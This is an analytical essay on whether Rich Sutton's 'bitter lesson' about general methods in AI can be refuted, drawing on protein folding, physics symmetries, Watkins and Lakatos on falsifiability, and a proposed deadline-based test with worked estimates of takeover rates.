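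Another of Brooks's objections still stands after seven years. A network for self-driving cars read a stop sign with pieces of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. Brooks blamed the lack of built-in colour constancy, the ability to recognise an object's colour under different lighting, and pointed out that people know stop signs are red. Branwen predicted in 2022 that the largest vision models would learn to resist deliberately misleading images without special work. He later noted that this was "not yet proven" and that researchers had abandoned the question.

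### Protein folding and physical symmetries

People disagree about whether protein folding supports the bitter lesson. Nottingham lists AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's 2020 system, among five examples of the lesson because it replaced specialists' handwritten formulas for the forces between atoms. Danilo Rezende, in the remark that Nielsen quotes, lists protein folding among the fields that progressed by combining domain knowledge with machine learning.

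AlphaFold 2 learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of known structures, but its designers also built in a good deal of geometry. One part of the network relied on the fact that the distances between any three amino acids must form a possible triangle. Another ensured that rotating the protein would rotate the predicted structure without otherwise changing it.

This counterexample has weakened over five years. In 2024, DeepMind dropped the guarantee about rotation in AlphaFold 3, which starts with a random cloud of atoms and gradually moves them into place. It learns about rotation from randomly rotated training examples, but it kept a version of the triangle calculations. In 2025, researchers at Apple dropped those too in SimpleFold, which is built from ordinary transformer layers. SimpleFold came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy but didn't generally match it. Its training data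 included millions of structures predicted by AlphaFold, so some of AlphaFold's built-in geometry may have reached it through the data, just as physics reaches ECMWF's learned weather model.

Kyle Cranmer's prediction about lattice field theory has probably held. A network can learn rotational symmetry from a modest number of rotated copies of its training examples, but lattice field theory has far more symmetries, because the physics stays the same under separate changes at every point of the grid. In a simplified example, each point has a switch with two positions, and flipping any combination of switches leaves the physics unchanged. A grid of 100 points then has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, descriptions of the same physical state. Nobody can train a network on all of them, but a designer can build the symmetry into the network. This fits Cranmer's guess that a network without the symmetry might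 need exponentially more data and computation.

A big enough fall in the price of computation could in principle overcome a fixed disadvantage, such as needing 1,000 times more data, but not one that doubles with each point added to the grid. A general method would need to discover the symmetry from a small sample, and there is no obvious reason more computation alone would let it do so.

Particle physicists are still comparing the two approaches. IAIFI, a US institute for AI and fundamental physics, describes a 2026 study of two networks, one with built-in physical structure and one that learns the rules from data. The researchers tested both on three tasks that require very fine distinctions, such as looking for signs of new physics after training on only approximate labels.

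### Which forecasts people remember

In 1998, Moravec described the move from hand-written programs to learning, so Nottingham's remark that the lesson can be seen only in hindsight is too strong. But Moravec described only a general direction. Neither he nor Sutton gave a way to tell which fields would change next, or when, which a researcher choosing a project needs to know.

Hindsight can also be inconclusive. All five of Nottingham's examples appeared after Sutton's essay, which makes them better evidence than Sutton's own four cases, though Nottingham also chose them because they fit. In the vision example, learned attention had supposedly made hand-designed assumptions about images obsolete. Three years later, Smith and colleagues showed that networks with those assumptions could do as well. The example would therefore have counted as a clear win for the lesson in 2021 but not in 2023.

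People also misremember what they expected. Branwen writes that critics dismissed GPT-3 at first, and that half a year later researchers were "scrambling to pontificate about how they had predicted it all along". This is one observer's impression, but Fischhoff's experiments would lead us to expect it.

Branwen is open to a similar criticism. He writes that the rise of deep learning was "easily predicted" by anyone who "listened to the right people", and names Moravec and four others. But he chose them after they turned out to be right, and he praises Moravec's 1998 forecast, not the one that pointed to 1986. *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, which he prepared with AI help for an interview in 2026, asks why Moravec has been silent for almost two decades "despite your vindication".

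A forecast can be right by luck. If 100 people each picked a random five-year period in the next century as the time when cheap computers will match the brain, on average about five of them would be right. Moravec has a better claim to foresight than they do because he published his reasoning and anyone can check it, although he had also published his reasoning in 1976.

Selection affects the sceptics' record too. Whiteson's and Brooks's claims are easy to find because both men were answering a famous essay. Many other researchers in 2019 were relying on built-in components of their own, usually without writing down a forecast. Nobody has counted how many of those components are still in use.

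## Whether any counterexample could refute the lesson

Sutton's claim that general methods are "ultimately the most effective" has no date attached, so it can't be shown wrong the way Moravec's forecast for 1986 was.

Spelled out, the lesson is that general methods eventually take the lead in every domain. Engineered systems leading in a domain for 50 years would not contradict this, because general methods could still take over later. The same is true of any finite record of failures. Sutton never writes "every domain", but "most domains" would be no easier to refute, since general methods could still take the lead in each exception.

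Even when a general method takes the lead, the result can be hard to interpret. Leela Chess Zero beat Stockfish in a TCEC final in 2019, but Stockfish had regained the title by July 2020, before it had a neural network. If "ultimately" means that general methods take the lead and never lose it, no finite record could confirm the claim either.

The philosopher John Watkins called sentences of this form "all-and-some" statements in *Between Analytic and Empirical* (1957). He was a follower of Karl Popper, who held that a theory is scientific only if one can specify an observation that would prove it wrong. One of Watkins's examples is the statement that every substance dissolves in some solvent. A chemist who dissolves salt in water has found an example in its favour, but one who fails to dissolve gold in 100 liquids has not found a counterexample, because the 101st might work.

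Watkins compared beliefs that can be confirmed but not refuted to the belief that a house is haunted. Someone who hears rustling at night takes it as confirmation, but a quiet night doesn't refute the belief, because ghosts are often invisible. He noted that people may treat a very few favourable instances as a triumphant vindication, and Sutton's essay gives four favourable instances.

Some all-and-some statements can be refuted, however. "Everybody has a mother" and "everybody has a soul-mate" have the same grammar, but we know where to look only in the first case. We could refute that statement by tracing a person's life back to its beginning and finding that it started in a test tube. Failing to find someone's soul-mate would not refute the second statement, because the soul-mate could be anywhere.

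Watkins imagines someone searching a region that contains a mermaid. A searcher who can explore the whole region will certainly find her, but one who can explore only a random tenth has a 10% chance. If the region grows and the explored area doesn't, that chance shrinks towards zero. Testing Sutton's claim is a similar search, through time instead of space. If a takeover by general methods is equally likely in any year of the next century, someone who watches for ten years has a 10% chance of seeing it. Ten years without a takeover is therefore weak evidence against the claim, and no evidence at all if the claim sets no time limit.

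His remedy is to add a limit. A researcher who looks for a cure for a disease and gives up after three years has, in effect, refuted the claim that three years of hard research would find one. If the researcher never gives up, no failure can refute the belief that a cure will be found.

A published reply, *Empirical Statements And Falsifiability*, disputes Watkins's conclusion that such statements are not empirical. The disagreement is about which statements should be called empirical. On either view, the failure of 100 solvents doesn't rule out that another would work.

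A well-supported theory could refute the lesson, though a list of failures can't. As Watkins pointed out, "every substance has a solvent" conflicts with the law "gold is insoluble", which experiments can test. The nearest thing to such a law in this debate is Cranmer's suggestion about lattice field theory, that a network without the built-in symmetries may need exponentially more data and computation. Suppose the computation needed doubles with each switch in the simplified grid of 100. If the price of computation halves every two years, the general method needs 200 years to make up the difference, and each extra switch adds two more. A defender could still say that the general method will win eventually, but only by assuming that prices keep falling at that pace for centuries.

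### When protecting a theory is reasonable

Popper's standard may be too strict, because good scientists often keep theories that seem to have failed. The philosopher Imre Lakatos built an alternative on such cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), one of them was Mercury, whose orbit shifts in a way that Newton's theory couldn't explain. Astronomers knew this for decades but kept Newton's theory until Einstein's appeared, and Lakatos thought they were right to keep it.

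Copernicus's followers waited much longer. If the Earth goes round the Sun, the nearest stars should appear to shift against the more distant ones over the year. Astronomers didn't measure this shift until 1838, nearly three centuries after Copernicus published his theory in 1543, because it was too small for earlier telescopes to detect.

Lakatos divided a research programme into a hard core, which its supporters refuse to give up, and a protective belt of assumptions, which they adjust when a prediction fails. For the bitter lesson, the core would be that cheaper computation lets general methods overtake methods that rely on built-in knowledge. The belt would include assumptions about how long this takes, which methods count as general, and which tasks count as AI.

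Lakatos thought adjusting the protective belt was legitimate as long as the programme kept predicting surprising things and some of them came true. He called such a programme progressive. A degenerating programme makes no new predictions, or its predictions keep failing and its supporters explain the failures afterwards. His example was Marxism, which predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialised society. When it happened in Russia, Marxists found an explanation for that too.

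The lesson has had some surprising successes, such as the rise of language models after Sutton's essay and Moravec's 1998 forecast about learning. But its defenders have three replies to counterexamples, and each can be either a real prediction or an excuse.

### "Not yet"

The "not yet" reply is that a counterexample is a temporary detour which more computation will end. A serious argument supports this reply. *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes the long dominance of hand-written rules and symbols to scarce computation, which forced people to simplify. Its example is a traffic light. A driver can't predict the path of every nearby car and pedestrian, and the light makes much of that prediction unnecessary. If rules exist because computation is scarce, they should become less dominant as it becomes plentiful.

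Scarce computation isn't the only reason for rules, though. Two drivers with unlimited computing power would still have to agree on who goes first, and a traffic light settles that. Answering a counterexample with "not yet" is therefore weak when the rule does something other than save computation.

Where the reply does apply, a defender can turn it into a forecast. Suppose an engineered system gets 2% of cases wrong, a general method gets 8% wrong, and each tenfold increase in computation cuts the general method's errors by a third. The general method will need about 3.4 tenfold increases to catch up. If the price of computation halves every two years, a constant budget buys a tenfold increase every 6.6 years, so the general method should catch up in about 23 years. Its error rate should be about 3.6% after 13 years, and if it is still 6%, the forecast is failing. If the engineered system's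 errors also fall by a third every 6.6 years, the general method will never catch up.

Weather forecasting is a good test because for decades a defender of the lesson could have said that learned models would eventually overtake physics models. That prediction has turned out partly right, since ECMWF now runs a learned model alongside its physics model. But an agency that stopped developing physics models in 1980 would have issued worse forecasts for decades, and the learned model was trained on data that physics models helped to produce. Forecasters therefore could not have skipped physics modelling.

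Sutton's one hint about timing is that massively more computation becomes available "over a slightly longer time than a typical research project". A few paragraphs later, he says that Go repeated the pattern of chess "only delayed by a further 20 years". These statements don't contradict each other, because the first is about when computation arrives and the second is about when general methods win. But a researcher who reads the first as a guide to the second will expect to wait perhaps five or ten years. Go would have counted as a refutation if the deadline had been ten years after chess, but it counts as a success if the deadline is 20.

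### "That part is general"

Another reply accepts that a system with human ideas in it has won, but says those ideas are general methods and not built-in knowledge.

Reclassifying an apparent counterexample is sometimes a useful clarification. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* separates domain knowledge from domain specialisation, so the success of a system that works only on proteins doesn't count against the lesson. This distinction is reasonable because someone can check how much the designers needed to know about proteins. But if every idea is called general once it has succeeded, no hybrid can be a counterexample.

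In 2019 Sutton treated convolution as one of the few things a modern vision network still needed, so the defeat of SIFT features by convolutional networks supported the lesson. After vision transformers had overtaken convolutional networks, Nottingham treated convolution as a human assumption that scale had made unnecessary, and that supported the lesson too. Each writer was consistent, since each classified convolution only once. But a reader who accepts both accounts has counted convolution on the lesson's side when it was winning and on the opposing side when it was losing.

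A better test would be to move the component unchanged to an unrelated task and see whether it helps. Convolution helps with photographs and sound but suited chess badly, so it is general across a fairly wide but limited range of tasks. One could score this generality by degree before knowing which network won, and Deep Blue's table for rooks would score close to zero.

### "That isn't AI"

A defender of the lesson could answer Nielsen's examples of operating systems and pocket calculators by saying that Sutton was writing about AI. Nielsen thought deep learning would not do such work routinely for decades, if ever.

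The calculator is the harder example for a defender of the lesson. A processor adds two numbers in a single operation. A language model the size of Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, needs about 140 billion operations to produce each token of the answer, and could still get it wrong. When the price of computation halves, both become half as expensive, so the ratio between them stays the same. The rule for addition is also exact, so a general method can't improve on it. The defender therefore can't reply that general methods haven't won yet, and has to argue that arithmetic falls outside AI.

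Operating systems are a less clear counterexample, because language models now write a good deal of ordinary software, although the programs they write still consist of explicit rules. A critic of the lesson can correctly say that rules run the computer, but a defender is also right that a general method increasingly writes those rules. A fair comparison therefore requires deciding beforehand whether to judge the finished program or how it was written.

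A defender could look for a principled limit on the lesson in what Sutton has said about intelligence. In the September 2025 interview with Patel, he endorsed John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals". He denied that predicting the next word is a real goal, because the prediction doesn't influence what comes next. A calculator has no goals in this sense, so the definition would exclude it. But a network that labels photographs doesn't influence the photographs, and a speech recogniser doesn't influence what people say, so the definition would also exclude computer vision and speech recognition, which are half of Sutton's evidence. Sutton hasn't proposed this limit himself.

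### Language models

Patel told Sutton that people had used his essay to justify building ever larger language models. Sutton replied that it was "an interesting question" whether these models are a case of the bitter lesson. He said they use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", since they learn from what people have written. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which he said would be "another instance of the bitter lesson".

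Half an hour later, Patel asked Sutton what had surprised him over his career, and Sutton named language models. He found their success and AlphaGo's gratifying because simple principles were "winning the day".

A believer could credit learning and massive computation if language models stay ahead, or say that human knowledge has lost again if a system that learns from experience replaces them. Sutton predicts the second outcome but gives no date. In the interview, Patel proposed a hybrid that uses a language model as the starting point for learning from experience. Companies already do something like this when they apply reinforcement learning in post-training. Sutton thinks starting from human text will prove a mistake. If such hybrids were still the best systems in 2040, that would count against him, unless someone had by then reclassified human text as just another source of data.

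Counterexamples can refute the hard reading of the lesson, that scale is all anyone needs. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) argues that scale is necessary but can't by itself explain recent progress, and Chinchilla already provides a counterexample because it outperformed a model that used more computation. A fair count of past cases could refute the soft reading, that approaches based on human knowledge have historically lost. But a claim about the past alone is no guide to what to work on next.

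In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, Rogers (2026) doubts that many language researchers seriously hold the hard reading, and mainly challenges the soft one by asking whose knowledge it means. Sutton's essay is about what researchers build in, which leaves a loophole for what other people put into the training data. A Go program can easily generate its own games and choose which positions to study, but someone has to write each text that a language model learns from. Text written by another model doesn't solve the problem, because that model learned from people too. Developers also select training text by testing which selections improve scores on chosen benchmarks. Rogers compares this to the old practice of writing hundreds of patterns by hand, except that developers now collect hundreds of examples of each pattern.

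Rogers and Sutton agree that language models depend on human knowledge but disagree about whether anything could replace it. Rogers thinks the dependence is unavoidable when human knowledge is a large part of what a system has to model. Sutton thinks a system can learn from the consequences of its actions instead. Rogers replies that such learning can harm other people, as it would if a company trained its customer service chatbot on live customers, who would suffer from the chatbot's mistakes.

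Rogers's claim is riskier than Sutton's because a single system that mastered language without human text would refute it, whereas no number of failed attempts would refute Sutton's. For a fair test, they would need to agree on a deadline and on whether a customer's complaints count as experience or as human knowledge.

### What can fail in the essay

Evidence could refute, as stated, two of the four observations on which Sutton bases the lesson. One is that AI researchers have often tried to build in knowledge, which a historian could check and hardly anyone disputes. The other is that doing so "always helps in the short term". Slides by Rogers quote Fred Jelinek, who led IBM's speech group, as saying, "Every time I fire a linguist, the performance of the speech recognizer goes up." Taken literally, this contradicts Sutton, because the linguists' knowledge was making the system worse straight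 away. The remark is a quip, but a careful experiment could show the same thing.

A case in which built-in knowledge failed even in the short term would contradict Sutton's claim that it always helps at first. It wouldn't trouble a believer much, though, since it would make built-in knowledge look less useful than he says. His advice rests on two observations about the long run, that built-in knowledge leads to a plateau and that breakthroughs eventually come from scaling search and learning, and he doesn't say when either should happen.

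A defender can also say that the lesson is a rule of thumb for choosing research, to be judged by how well it works. Nielsen similarly calls it a "heuristic model" to keep in mind, not a reliable argument for all circumstances. Watkins offers some support for this defence. He thought that a belief such as "every event has a cause" can guide research well even though no observation could refute it, because it keeps people looking for causes. He even thought that stubbornly holding such a belief is sometimes more fruitful than accepting the lessons of experience.

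The benefit of following Sutton's advice can also be measured. The best available evidence is Yousefi and Collins's study of vision papers, which found that papers from 2010 that followed the advice more closely were no more influential later. Citations are a crude measure of influence, so this is weak evidence against the advice. The length of the wait matters more to a researcher, because a method that wins in 40 years is little help to someone with a five-year grant.

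### A test with a deadline

A fair test would fix its terms before anyone knew the results. The organisers would list domains from existing public contests in which engineered or hybrid systems currently lead, whether or not people call the tasks AI. They would define built-in knowledge, general methods and hybrids, and have people classify each system without seeing its score. They would also set a deadline and decide in how many of these domains general methods must take the lead by then for the test to count as a success for the lesson.

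They would have to choose the measure of performance in advance too. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend registering several measures beforehand, because some apparently sudden jumps in ability come from the way people score the answers. Suppose a program must get all five digits of a sum right. If it gets each digit right half the time, about 3% of its answers will be correct. At 80% per digit, 33% will be correct, and at 95%, 77%. Steady progress on digits can therefore look like a leap to someone who scores only whole answers, and they may record the takeover in a different year from someone who scores digits.

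Choosing a deadline is the hardest part, because it requires an estimate of how long takeovers usually take. In an invented history of ten domains, general methods took over in six, after 5, 8, 10, 15, 20 and 25 years. Engineered systems still lead in the other four, after 10, 20, 30 and 40 years.

The six completed waits average 13.8 years. Looking only at successes, as Sutton did, gives this figure, which is much too low because it leaves out the four domains still waiting. Counting those four as if they had switched today raises the average to 18.3 years, which is still too low because their waits will continue past today.

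A better method counts every year in which a takeover could have happened. The six domains that switched contribute 83 years and the other four contribute 100, for a total of 183. Six takeovers in 183 years is a rate of about 3.3% a year. If the rate is constant, the average wait is 183 ÷ 6, or about 30 years, more than twice the figure from the successes alone.

The average wait for a takeover affects how useful the heuristic is. A researcher who bets on general methods has about a 30% chance of seeing a takeover within a five-year project if the average wait is 13.8 years, but only about 15% if it is 30 years.

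It also gives the organisers a number to test. If they follow 20 domains for ten years and the average wait is 30 years, they should expect five or six takeovers, with only about a 5% chance of two or fewer. A defender who accepts these terms and then sees one takeover has lost. With the 13.8-year average, the defender would have predicted about ten.

The estimate rests on only six takeovers, and by the usual 95% calculation the true average could be anywhere from 14 to 83 years. The rate of takeovers may also change over time. Sutton's mechanism suggests that it should rise as computation gets cheaper, but it could fall if the easiest domains switch early and leave the hard ones.

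We also can't tell from the invented history whether a takeover is slow or will never come. Suppose a fifth of all domains never switch and the rest switch at 5% a year. The ten records are almost as likely under this assumption as under the constant rate, with a ratio of 1.2 to 1. Even 80 years without a switch in one domain would favour this assumption over the constant rate by only about three to one.

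A failed test would refute only the version of the lesson that sets a deadline. Defenders could extend the deadline from ten years to fifteen, just as Watkins's researcher could keep looking for the cure. Lakatos would allow this if the reason for the new date also made a new prediction, such as that an error rate would fall by a stated amount in the meantime. If that prediction failed and they extended the deadline again, they would be explaining away failures, as he accused the Marxists of doing.
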